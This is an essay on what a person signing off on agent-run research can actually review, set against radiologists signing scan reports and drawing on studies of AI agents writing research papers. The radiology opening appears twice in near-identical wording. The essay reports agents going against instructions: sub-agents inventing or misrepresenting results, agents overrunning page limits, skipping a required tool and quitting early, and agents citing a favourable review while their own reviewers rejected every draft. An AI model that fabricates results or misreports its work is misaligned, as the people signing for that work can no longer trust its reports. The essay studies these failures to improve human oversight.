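# Reviewing agent-run research: final outputs, full records or sampled steps

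## What does a signature certify, in radiology and in research?

A person who signs off on a piece of work states, by name, that others may rely on it, and is accountable for that statement. Radiologists sign reports on scans, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, and scientists put their names to papers. The signer has rarely done all of the work and often has not seen all of it, so the signature's value depends on what the signer reviewed before signing and whether that was enough.

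Research run by AI agents makes it hard to say what a signature certifies. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, for example to run code or search the web, and takes many steps towards a goal. Agents can take a project from a question to a finished paper through hundreds of decisions, code changes and experiments, and the person who signs the paper will have watched few of them. That person could check the paper, the full record of how it was produced, or a sample of the steps.

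Radiology is a good place to start because a radiologist also signs for a conclusion that others act on without redoing the work, and radiologists have published counts of their own mistakes since at least 1949.

### One read, from request to signature

An imagined patient has a cough that will not go away, so her doctor orders a chest CT, which uses X-rays to build a stack of cross-sectional images, or slices. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, the request should include the relevant signs and symptoms, and a specific question helps.

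A radiologist compares the new images with the patient's earlier scans, if there are any. She might see a nodule, a small rounded spot, that was not there two years ago. Her report describes the nodule under "findings" and gives her conclusion under "impression". The impression includes a specific diagnosis if she can give one, the alternatives if she can't, and any follow-up she advises. If something prevents her from answering the question of the doctor who ordered the scan, she should say what it is. Once she has proofread and signed the report, it is final and becomes the definitive record of what the examination showed.

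The federal rule for US hospitals, as given in FindLaw's *Condition of participation* (January 2025 text), requires radiologists to sign reports of their own interpretations and hospitals to keep the reports and images for at least five years. The signature therefore covers the radiologist's reading of the images, and nothing in that wording extends it to a doctor's decision to order one scan rather than another.

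The radiologist does have to read the scan herself, though. The American College of Radiology treats an interpretation as the act of an individual. Under its policy, technologists, nurses and other non-physicians should not produce one, even in draft and even under a physician's supervision, though there is an exception for physicians in training. That rules out having a technologist read the scan and the radiologist look over the wording. The policy is about people, not software, but it sets a much stricter standard for signing than scientists use.

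A radiologist's signature certifies roughly that they looked at the evidence with ordinary competence and that the report says what they think it shows. It doesn't promise that the report is right. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, describes a report as an opinion, a conclusion reached after weighing evidence. According to a Wisconsin appeals court he quotes, negligence therefore depends on whether the radiologist used the skill and care that a reasonable physician would use, and a radiologist can do so and still miss something that, in hindsight, is plainly there.

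### Why the radiologist can check before she signs

Four properties of the read make this kind of signing workable.

- Nearly all the evidence is in view. The images, the request and the earlier scans are on the screen in front of her.
- The finding is discrete. There is a nodule in the upper lobe or there isn't, and she can point at it.
- The inference from image to finding is short. Between the bright spot on the slice and the word "nodule" there are one or two judgements, and a colleague can follow them without having been in the room.
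- A second reader can redo the whole task in minutes, starting from the same images and ignoring the first reader's answer.

A bounded artifact is an object that contains nearly all the evidence for its conclusion and that a person can examine whole in one sitting. Brady notes that someone else can later re-read virtually everything a radiologist does, which is much less true of other medical specialties. He also cites a finding that error rates on body CT rise substantially once a radiologist reads more than 20 cases in a day. Twenty scans in an eight-hour day would allow 24 minutes each, which suggests that reading even a large study takes minutes. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists look at every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast).

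### How well practice fits the picture

Fairly well, but each of the four properties is weaker than it looks.

Radiologists can look directly at something in a scan without noticing it. A CT study can contain hundreds of slices, and in Britain the number of images per CT examination grew by 49% to 75% from 2007 to 2010, depending on the part of the body. Brady describes an experiment from Harvard's Visual Attention Lab in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five CTs, each of 100 to 500 images, for lung nodules. In the last CT, a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule faded in and out next to a nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

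Radiologists miss real abnormalities in the same way they missed the gorilla, though one could argue that someone looking for nodules should ignore a gorilla because it is not a disease. In 2014, two US Army radiologists, Kim and Mansfield, classified 1,269 errors from their hospital's case conferences. In 42%, the abnormality was visible and the radiologist did not report it. In another 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for more, and in 7% the abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of the series.

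Readers also rely on earlier reports, which can lead them to repeat a previous reader's mistake. Radiologists call this alliterative error. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a patient with a clearly visible round structure on three successive chest X-rays, which the radiologist missed each time. The commentary says the first miss may have been a simple error of judgement but attributes the second and third to the earlier reports. In *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) found experimentally that radiologists can overlook breast cancer in a mammogram when they have prior diagnostic information about it.

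Kim and Mansfield's cases give some idea of how often radiologists copy an error from an earlier report. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reported that the errors came from 656 examinations with a delayed diagnosis, and that on average 251 days passed between the first error and the correct diagnosis. In 30% of the examinations, or about 197, the radiologists who read later scans also missed the diagnosis. Kim and Mansfield attributed only 6% of the errors, about 76, to uncritical reliance on an earlier report, so most of the repeated misses must have had some other cause, perhaps that the abnormality was still hard to see on later scans. Ignoring earlier scans can also cause errors, and failing to consult them accounted for a further 5%.

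The choice of scan comes before the read and determines what evidence there will be. According to *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, radiologists decide before a CT whether to inject a contrast agent and at which phase after the injection to take the images, and software then reconstructs the pictures from a much larger mass of data. *Systemic Error in Radiology* (2017) lists the ordering of inappropriate studies among the failures that the profession underrates because it focuses on interpretation. A radiologist can read the wrong scan correctly, and a second reader who starts from the same images will agree with her without learning what a different scan would have shown.

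Findings are also less discrete than the nodule example suggests. Brady insists that interpretation is not a choice between normal and abnormal, and he prefers "discrepancy" to "error" for many disagreements because competent readers often differ reasonably. In a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CTs without seeing the first reports. They had written half of those reports themselves. They had major disagreements with other people's reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. I would not read anything into the difference with so few scans, but both rates are large.

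## What does a signature certify, in radiology and in research?

A person who signs off on a piece of work states, by name, that others may rely on it, and is accountable for that statement. Radiologists sign reports on scans, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, and scientists put their names to papers. The signer has rarely done all of the work and often has not seen all of it, so how far others can rely on the signature depends on what the signer looked at before signing and whether that was enough.

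Research run by AI agents makes it hard to say what a signature certifies. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as code execution or web search, to work towards a goal over many steps. Agents can take a project from a question to a finished paper through hundreds of decisions, code changes and experiments, and the person who signs the result will have watched few of them. That person could check the paper, the full record of how it was produced, or a sample of the steps.

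Radiology is a good place to start because radiologists also sign for conclusions that other people act on without redoing the work, and published counts of their mistakes go back to at least 1949.

### One read, from request to signature

Suppose a patient has a cough that will not go away, and her doctor orders a chest CT, a scan that uses X-rays to build a stack of cross-sectional images, or slices. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, the request should include the relevant signs and symptoms, and a specific question helps.

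The radiologist compares the images with the patient's earlier scans, if there are any. She sees a nodule, a small rounded spot, that was not there two years ago. Her report describes it under "findings" and gives her conclusion under "impression". There she gives a specific diagnosis if she can, or the alternatives if she can't, and any follow-up she advises. If something prevents her from answering the doctor's question, she should say what. Once she has proofread and signed the report, it is final and becomes the definitive record of what the examination showed.

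The federal rule for US hospitals, as quoted in FindLaw's *Condition of participation* (January 2025 text), requires radiologists to sign reports of their own interpretations and hospitals to keep the reports and images for at least five years. The signature therefore covers the radiologist's reading of the scan, and nothing in the quoted wording extends it to the doctor's decision to order that scan rather than another.

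The radiologist must still do the reading herself. The American College of Radiology treats an interpretation as the act of an individual, and its policy is that technologists, nurses and other non-physicians should not produce one, even in draft and under a physician's supervision. Physicians in training are an exception. The policy rules out having a technologist read the scan and the radiologist look over the wording. It is about people, not software, but it sets a much stricter standard for signing than the one scientists use.

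A radiologist's signature certifies roughly that they looked at the evidence with ordinary competence and reported what they think it shows. It doesn't mean that the report is right. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, describes a report as an opinion, a conclusion reached after weighing evidence. He quotes a Wisconsin appeals court's view that negligence depends on whether the radiologist used the skill and care that a reasonable physician would use, and that a radiologist can do so and still miss something that is plainly there in hindsight.

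### Why the radiologist can check before she signs

Four properties of the read make this kind of signing workable.

- Nearly all the evidence is in view. The images, the request and the earlier scans are on the screen in front of her.
- The finding is discrete. There is a nodule in the upper lobe or there isn't, and she can point at it.
- The inference from image to finding is short. Between the bright spot on the slice and the word "nodule" there are one or two judgements, and a colleague can follow them without having been in the room.
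- A second reader can redo the whole task in minutes, starting from the same images and ignoring the first reader's answer.

A bounded artifact contains nearly all the evidence for its conclusion, and a person can examine it whole in one sitting. Brady notes that virtually everything a radiologist does stays available for someone else to re-read later, which is much less true of other medical specialties. He also cites a finding that error rates on body CT rise substantially when a radiologist reads more than 20 cases in a day. Twenty scans in an eight-hour day would allow 24 minutes each, which suggests that even a large study can be read in minutes. A second reading is routine in traditional Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists read the mammograms (X-rays of the breast), according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

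### How well practice fits the picture

Fairly well, but each of the four properties is weaker than it looks.

A radiologist can look straight at something on a scan without noticing it. A CT study can run to hundreds of slices, and in Britain the number of images per CT examination grew by between 49% and 75% from 2007 to 2010, depending on the part of the body. Brady describes an experiment from Harvard's Visual Attention Lab in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five CTs, each of 100 to 500 images, for lung nodules. In the last CT, the experimenters faded a picture of a gorilla in and out close to a nodule. The gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule, but 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

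Radiologists make similar errors with real abnormalities, not only with a gorilla that a good nodule-finder arguably ought to ignore. In 2014 Kim and Mansfield, two radiology researchers, classified 1,269 errors from case conferences at a US Army medical centre. In 42% the abnormality was visible and the radiologist did not report it. In another 22% the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for more, and in 7% the abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of the series.

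Radiologists also rely on earlier reports, and can repeat a mistake because the previous reader made it, which is called alliterative error. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a patient whose radiology reports failed to mention a clearly visible round structure on three successive chest X-rays. The first miss may have been a simple error of judgement, but the commentary attributes the second and third to the influence of the earlier reports. In an experiment, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, found that radiologists can overlook breast cancer in a mammogram when they have prior diagnostic information.

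Kim and Mansfield's cases give some idea of how common this is. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reported that their errors came from 656 examinations with a delayed diagnosis, and that in 30% of these, about 197, the radiologists who read later scans also missed the diagnosis. Kim and Mansfield attributed only 6% of the errors, about 76, to uncritical reliance on an earlier report, so most of the repeated misses must have had some other cause, perhaps just that a hard-to-see abnormality stays hard to see. Failing to consult the earlier scans caused a further 5% of the errors, about as many as relying on the earlier report.

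The choice of scan comes before the read and determines what evidence there will be. According to *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, radiologists who supervise CT choose how to give the contrast agent and at which phase to take the images. *Systemic Error in Radiology* (2017) lists ordering inappropriate studies among the failures that get too little attention compared with errors of interpretation. If a radiologist reads the wrong scan correctly, a second reader who starts from the same images will agree with her without learning what the right scan would have shown.

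Findings are also less discrete than the nodule example suggests. Brady insists that interpretation is not a choice between normal and abnormal, and he prefers "discrepancy" to "error" for many disagreements, because conscientious readers can reasonably differ. In a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CTs without seeing the first reports. They had reported half of the scans themselves. They had major disagreements with other people's reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. The difference between the two rates means little with so few scans, but both are high. Re-reading a scan is easy, but it produces a second opinion that may be no closer to the truth than the first.

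### Error rates, and what they are rates of

Published error rates for radiology range from a few per cent to 90%, depending on what researchers counted as an error and which scans they included. The most quoted figure is a day-to-day rate of 3–5% across all the examinations radiologists report, including normal ones. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives a similar everyday rate of about 4%, but a rate of 33% on films that contain an abnormality. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 urgent CT and MRI scans that trainees reported during 21 overnight shifts and consultants later reviewed.

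| Rate | Of what | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–5% | All studies in daily practice, normal and abnormal | Brady |
| 33% | Films that contain an abnormality, against an expert consensus | *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* |
| 14.5% any discrepancy, 1.8% major | Trainees' provisional reports on urgent CT and MRI | *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* |
| 13% major, 21% minor | Brain and nerve CT and MRI that general radiologists read first and specialists read again | Brady |
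| 31–37% discordant | CT scans of cancer patients | Brady |
| 40% missed | Earlier chest X-rays of patients who later turned out to have lung cancer | Brady |
| 41% or 75% showed signs of cancer | Earlier mammograms of women with a later breast cancer diagnosis; 41% when reviewers did not know, 75% when they did | Brady |

The 4% and the 33% are compatible. If radiologists never raised false alarms and missed a third of abnormalities, an overall error rate of 4% would mean that about one study in eight was abnormal. A department manager can reasonably care about the 4%, but the 33% is more relevant to a patient who has the disease. If the radiologist misses it, her signed report looks the same as a healthy patient's.

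In the mammogram row, the figure is 41% when reviewers didn't know of the later diagnosis and 75% when they did. Any figure for what a check "should have caught" can be inflated in the same way if the person counting already knows where the mistake is.

### When a machine has already given an answer

So far the radiologist has formed her own opinion. Increasingly, she also sees a suggestion from software, and she may treat it as she treats an old report. The tendency to favour what an automated system suggests is called automation bias.

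In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast imaging findings, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the other 40. The 11 inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the 11 moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for the five very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%.

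Those drops are startling, but they should be interpreted with care. They compare responses to right and wrong suggestions, so they combine the help of a good suggestion with the harm of a bad one. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, and that the study measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The experimenters also chose the 30% error rate. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment on brain scans, found that experience made more difference. Nine readers each read 20 cases with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 of 30 without the marks to 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 either way.

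The largest test of the whole arrangement had more encouraging results. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening with two readers or to screening supported by AI. The AI system scored each mammogram's risk, used the score to send it to one reader or two, and marked suspicious spots for them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 82 cases against 93 in Lund University's count.

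That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI support is not worse by more than 20%, and it narrowly did, with a confidence interval running from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Specificity was 98.5% for both, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

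MASAI and the 2023 experiment measured different things, so the trial does not refute the experiment. Dratsch and colleagues isolated the cases in which the machine was wrong. MASAI averaged over all cases. It used a real system, which made its own mistakes at its own rate, and added a second human reader for examinations the system scored as risky. A signer can do better on average with a machine's help and still struggle to catch the machine's errors. Missed cancers also surface, so two years of follow-up could show who had been right in the trial, but wrong conclusions in research papers do not come to light on a predictable schedule.

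### What authors sign for

Scientific authorship is a looser kind of signature. The best-known definition in medicine is in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, published by the ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors. It requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means making sure that questions about accuracy or integrity are properly investigated and answered, not claiming to have checked everything. Authors should also know which co-author is responsible for which part, and have confidence in their co-authors' integrity.

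In January 2026 the ICMJE added that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results (ICMJE, 2026). Again, this requires only the ability, so an author who never reviewed the data would not have broken the rule. A radiologist, by contrast, has to have read the scan herself.

To the extent that this works, it works because a person is responsible for each part. An author who did not clean the data relies on the one who did, and that person has signed too. The ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work, and it makes humans responsible for whatever the AI contributed. It says they should carefully review and edit the result, since AI output can sound authoritative and be wrong. This advice is clear enough for a paragraph that a chatbot drafted. But when agents have cleaned the data, run the analysis and written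 the paper, the remaining author answers for parts that no colleague has signed for, and "the result" could mean several different things.

### What agents leave behind

Suppose a hospital researcher asks an agent to find out whether a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays still works on images from a second hospital. The agent that directs the project, the orchestrator, gives parts of the job to other agents, called sub-agents. One searches the literature, another prepares the images, and another runs the tests.

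All of them work in steps. A step is one output of an agent, together with any tool call (an instruction to run a program, open a file or search the web). Most steps are routine, such as listing the files in a folder or fixing a typo that crashed a script. But now the sub-agent that prepares the images finds 900 without a clear label and drops them. If those were the hard cases, the model will look better than it is. A step like this, where an agent chooses between alternatives that could change the conclusion, is a decision point, and in the record it may look just like a routine step.

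The transcript contains, in order, an agent's messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and what the tools returned. An execution log contains what the programs that the agent ran recorded while running, such as settings, scores and failures. In the example, the transcript would contain the sub-agent's remark about the unlabelled images and the command that removed them. The log might contain only the number of images the test program loaded and the accuracy it computed.

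At the end, the researcher receives the final output, usually a paper or report. The full record of the project includes this output, the code, the execution logs and the transcripts.

She now has to decide what to review before she signs. She could review only the final output, which contains the conclusion and the agents' own account of how they reached it. She could review the full record, which contains nearly all the evidence but is far too long to examine the way she would a scan. Or she could review a sample of steps from the record, chosen at random or because they look like decision points.

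## What does a research project run by agents leave to review?

The hospital researcher and her pneumonia model are imaginary, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two real projects of this kind in detail. The work is part of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). The paper that introduced CRUX, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argues for giving agents long, messy, real-world tasks and studying a few attempts closely, as a complement to benchmarks that a computer can score.

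Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

### Two questions and six days

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, which the team calls Personas, is about whether researchers can break a language model's stable patterns of behaviour into separate traits and control those traits by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

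The second concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new data and use a distinctive feature of this kind of model.

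Each agent had $3,000 of model credits, a smaller budget for rented graphics processors (GPUs), a virtual computer, access to the open web and 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model use tools and start sub-agents. One sub-agent served as a reviewer and saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form.

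People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline, and to ask for a more readable paper. They gave no advice on how to answer either question.

### What the agents decided, and when

The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration to evaluate three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results, disregarded the other two and finished exploring after five hours. The team had seen the same haste in pilot runs, so they had barred the agent from starting to write for 48 hours unless a sub-agent judged the exploration sufficient. A sub-agent did so at the first request.

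The agent set out to show that a trained trait would carry over to behaviours outside the training. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped that claim and used its computing time to show that the negative result also held for other models. When its reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran stronger experiments. One of them compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget and overturned the paper's main claim. In the extra day, the agent tried a new method for nine hours, recorded that the method had failed, and stopped.

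The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then committed, 40 hours ahead of its own schedule, to a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. The paper went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". At one point, a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

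The table combines the spending and review verdicts that Kirgis and colleagues published with the authors' grades.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model credits spent | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| GPU budget spent | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |
| Verdicts from the agent's own reviewer | 4, all rejections | 10, all rejections |
| Grade from the paper's author | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
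| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

### What the graders saw and what the logs added

David Africa, who graded Personas, thought the traits looked hand-picked and that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Viet Nguyen, who graded TabPFN, called its central inference "proof by example", because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

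Both graders also praised parts of the work. The agents had reviewed the literature well and used hundreds of GPU-hours without trouble, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. Nguyen commended the honest account of limitations in the TabPFN paper. But he could not tell which detector had produced the results in one of its tables, because the main text and an appendix described different tests.

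The team then went through the logs and identified five ways in which the agents had failed.

- They misjudged the standard for publishable research. They rejected promising hypotheses on small, synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as findings.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. When AI reviewers attacked the research design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats.
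- They did not backtrack far enough. They reran individual experiments but never restarted the project, even though they could have given a fresh sub-agent the question without the history of failed attempts.
- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
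- They drifted from their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, and only one agent used the paid review tool that both had instructions to use.

Africa and Nguyen could see the thin data, the overreach and the page counts in the papers themselves. The evidence of the five hours of exploration and the unspent credits came from the run records. A signer who had only the agents' final reports might also have judged the work too favorably. Both agents cited as important context that one free AI review tool had recommended accepting early drafts, although their own reviewers had rejected every version.

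The team found no significant reward hacking, which it defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. Instead, the agents tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the tests failed. Some collaborators thought settling so early on a negative result was close to reward hacking, but it did not meet the team's definition.

Sub-agents invented or misrepresented results in five instances. The orchestrator, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five, and none reached the final draft. That is a good record, but the count would leave out any false result that both the orchestrator and the team missed.

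The study is a small test of what agents can do. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own view of how to answer the question. Africa also said that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. An agent could miss the point of his paper and still answer the question.

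The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

Some independent evidence supports the low grades. The agents' own reviewers raised many of the same objections from the PDF alone, but they reviewed only two papers, both bad, so it is unclear whether they can recognise quality or just reject everything. A repeat of the TabPFN project with different software and a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol) produced most of the same failures.

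The findings about the logs depend on how thoroughly people read them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, two of the team write that they and their colleagues spent over a hundred hours on the analysis. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that they used AI to help. Whether a hundred hours is a lot depends on how long the logs are.

### How long one record is

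A later paper, *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), gives the size of a record from the same series. It presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for navigating long agent transcripts and demonstrates it on an agent's attempt at the TabPFN question. That agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The graded agents ran on Opus 4.8, and none of the five runs that Kirgis and colleagues list used the older model. The figures below therefore describe a different run from the graded TabPFN run, and they don't show how Nguyen would have graded the Opus 4.7 agent's paper.

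The record contains:

- 580 outputs from the orchestrator, which made 554 tool calls. In other words, the orchestrator alone took 580 steps.
- 79 sub-agent deployments. In each, the orchestrator wrote instructions for a piece of work, such as checking citations or reviewing a draft, and handed it over.
- 57 operator messages. These came from a person on the chat app Telegram, who mostly helped the agent to get permissions and credentials and did not direct the research.
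- 8 context compactions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history grows too long, the software replaces much of it with a summary, and the agent carries on from that. Details that the summary leaves out can drop out of the agent's later work, and Kirgis and colleagues blame this partly for the way their agents forgot instructions.
- About 13 million generated tokens, 89% of them in the work of sub-agents. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a common rule of thumb is that one token is about three-quarters of an English word.

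At 0.75 words per token, 13 million tokens are 9.75 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, a normal speed for prose, would need 650 hours to read them. That is about 16 working weeks of 40 hours, not counting time to think about the material.

The orchestrator's 11% comes to about 1.4 million tokens, or 72 hours of reading. That averages a little over seven minutes for each of its 580 steps. The sub-agents' share averages about seven hours for each of the 79 deployments.

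These figures are rough and could be too high or too low. They leave out what the agents read but did not write, such as web pages, data files and program output, even though the transcript includes these tool results. Code is also slower to follow than prose. But much of the text is probably repetitive, because agents that revise a paper many times will write similar passages again and again, and a reader could skim those. Even if skimming cut the total by three-quarters, about 160 hours of reading would remain.

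If the graded runs left records of similar length, the team could have read less than a sixth of one of them in its hundred hours. That doesn't discredit the finding on reward hacking, since the team had AI help and could search for suspicious passages. But it does mean that "we reviewed the logs" can't imply that someone examined the whole record, as "I read the scan" does.

The tokens are also spread very unevenly across activities. Pilditch and colleagues had a model label the activities in the run, then added up the tokens for each. This count is broader because it includes new input as well as output, and it comes to 14.5 million tokens.

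| Activity | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewing its own paper | 7.8 million |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million |
| Engineering unrelated to the research, such as permissions | about 2.2 million |
| Coming up with solutions | about 22,000 |

At the same reading speed, the last row would take a little over an hour. That is probably an underestimate, because some of the thinking about solutions may be under other labels, as Pilditch and colleagues point out. Still, the passages that matter most to a signer could be a very small part of the record, and she would have to find them first.

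### The same record next to a CT scan

The agents' projects have none of the four properties that let a radiologist check a scan before she signs.

She has nearly all the evidence on her screen. In the Transect run, the evidence was spread over 131 sessions (separately logged conversations and tasks) and the files that passed between them. A single draft of the paper's experiments section accounts for 102 recorded cases of one session reading another's writing. A signer who read only the orchestrator's transcript would learn what the orchestrator asked its sub-agents to do, which may differ from what they did.

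She can point to a nodule, but there is no single place to point to for the graded TabPFN paper's main finding, that signals from inside the model do not help to detect harmful changes in the data. The evidence for that finding is everything the agent tried, and Nguyen saw that the case against it lies in the experiments the agent didn't run, most of which will not be in the record.

She gets from image to finding in one or two judgements. Pilditch and colleagues' labels divide the orchestrator's 580 outputs into 129 successive phases. The work went back and forth between building tests, running them and trying to disprove the results, and later between writing and reviewing. Most of the outputs probably involved no important decision, but nobody can tell from the outside which ones did.

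A second radiologist can re-read a scan in minutes, but repeating the graded TabPFN project would take six days and about $1,300 in model credits and GPUs, going by the first attempt. A new agent would also choose its own data and methods, so it would not be re-reading the same evidence. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and worked with real data that had shifted over time or between settings, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. It also reported a negative finding. Agreement between two radiologists is evidence about the images they both read, but two agents that reach similar conclusions by different routes may both be right or may share a tendency to give up early.

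Rerunning the code is much quicker than repeating the project. Each graded agent left a single script that reproduces all of its results. However, rerunning the script only repeats the calculations and doesn't test the choices behind them.

### What each layer contains and what it can lack

Having the full record does not mean having everything that happened. Each layer leaves things out, for different reasons.

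| Layer | What it contains | What it can lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final output | The conclusion, the reported experiments, the references | Methods the agent dropped, rejected drafts, the order in which it made its choices |
| Code | The programs, and sometimes a script that regenerates the results | Commands the agent ran once and did not save, earlier versions of files, the reason for a setting |
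| Execution logs | Settings, scores, failures | Failures that the software did not record, and what the agent concluded from a score |
| Transcripts | Messages, visible reasoning, tool calls, tool results | Hidden reasoning, which version of a file an agent read, whether it used what it read |

Even the final output, the shortest layer, can take a lot of checking. In the Transect run, the agent's paper cited 46 works. Pilditch and colleagues confirmed 20 in at least one of three registries of scientific publications and found matching titles for another eight. The other 18 were unconfirmed, compared with four of the 69 works cited in the human authors' paper. A real work can be missing from the registries, so this does not prove that the agent made any up, but someone would have to look up all 18.

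Code and logs can be complete and still hard to use. Kirgis and colleagues describe one of the repositories as a sprawling set of folders with no clear, reusable components, and say this is common in academic research too. An agent in one of their runs saved an access token, a kind of password, in the repository, so anyone sharing a full record should check it for secrets first.

How much of an agent's reasoning a transcript shows depends on what the model's provider releases, although transcripts seem the most complete layer and are supposed to contain everything an agent wrote and did. Some include the full text of the reasoning, and others only a summary or a redacted block. Prime Intellect, a company that had agents try to train a small language model faster, published almost everything from those runs, but it released reasoning streams only for the open-weights models (those anyone can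 download). For the other models, an outsider can see what the agent did but has less evidence of why.

The largest measured gap concerns what passed between agents. Pilditch and colleagues found 922 cases in the Transect run where one session opened a file that another had written. Simple rules gave a likely purpose for 150 of them, and a model supplied one for another 214, for instance that a sub-agent opened a review to respond to it. The purpose of the other 558 (61%) remained unclear.

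The list of 922 exchanges is also incomplete. The tracing left out messages that agents sent each other directly and some shell commands, which are typed instructions that agents often use to read and change files. If the sub-agent in the hospital example had removed its 900 unlabelled images with a shell command, this list might not show it.

A recorded file access shows that an agent opened a file, and perhaps that it had instructions to fix nine problems listed there, but not whether it fixed them. To find that out, a reviewer has to compare the drafts from before and after, and the record may not include every version. The order of the entries also doesn't show how much time passed between them or which agents were working at the same time.

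Some of these gaps come from the software that extracts and displays the record, and better tools could close them. Pilditch and colleagues suggest capturing the omitted commands and messages, and having the agents' software store file versions and whatever each sub-agent returns. These changes would make the record more complete but also longer.

Another approach is to have agents keep records that others can check. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports five runs in which an agent chose its own question, did the research on a laptop and had 12 hours to produce a first draft. The agent had to record its plans before running the experiments that used them, and log each call to another AI model. It also had to list every claim with its evidence, mark the exploratory claims, and supply one script that regenerates all the numbers, tables and figures without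 calling an AI.

A reviewer built on a different company's model then recomputed every first draft from these records and found problems of interpretation, which the agent later fixed. A human signer could use the same records to trace one claim to its evidence and check that the plan came before the result, without reading the transcript from the beginning.

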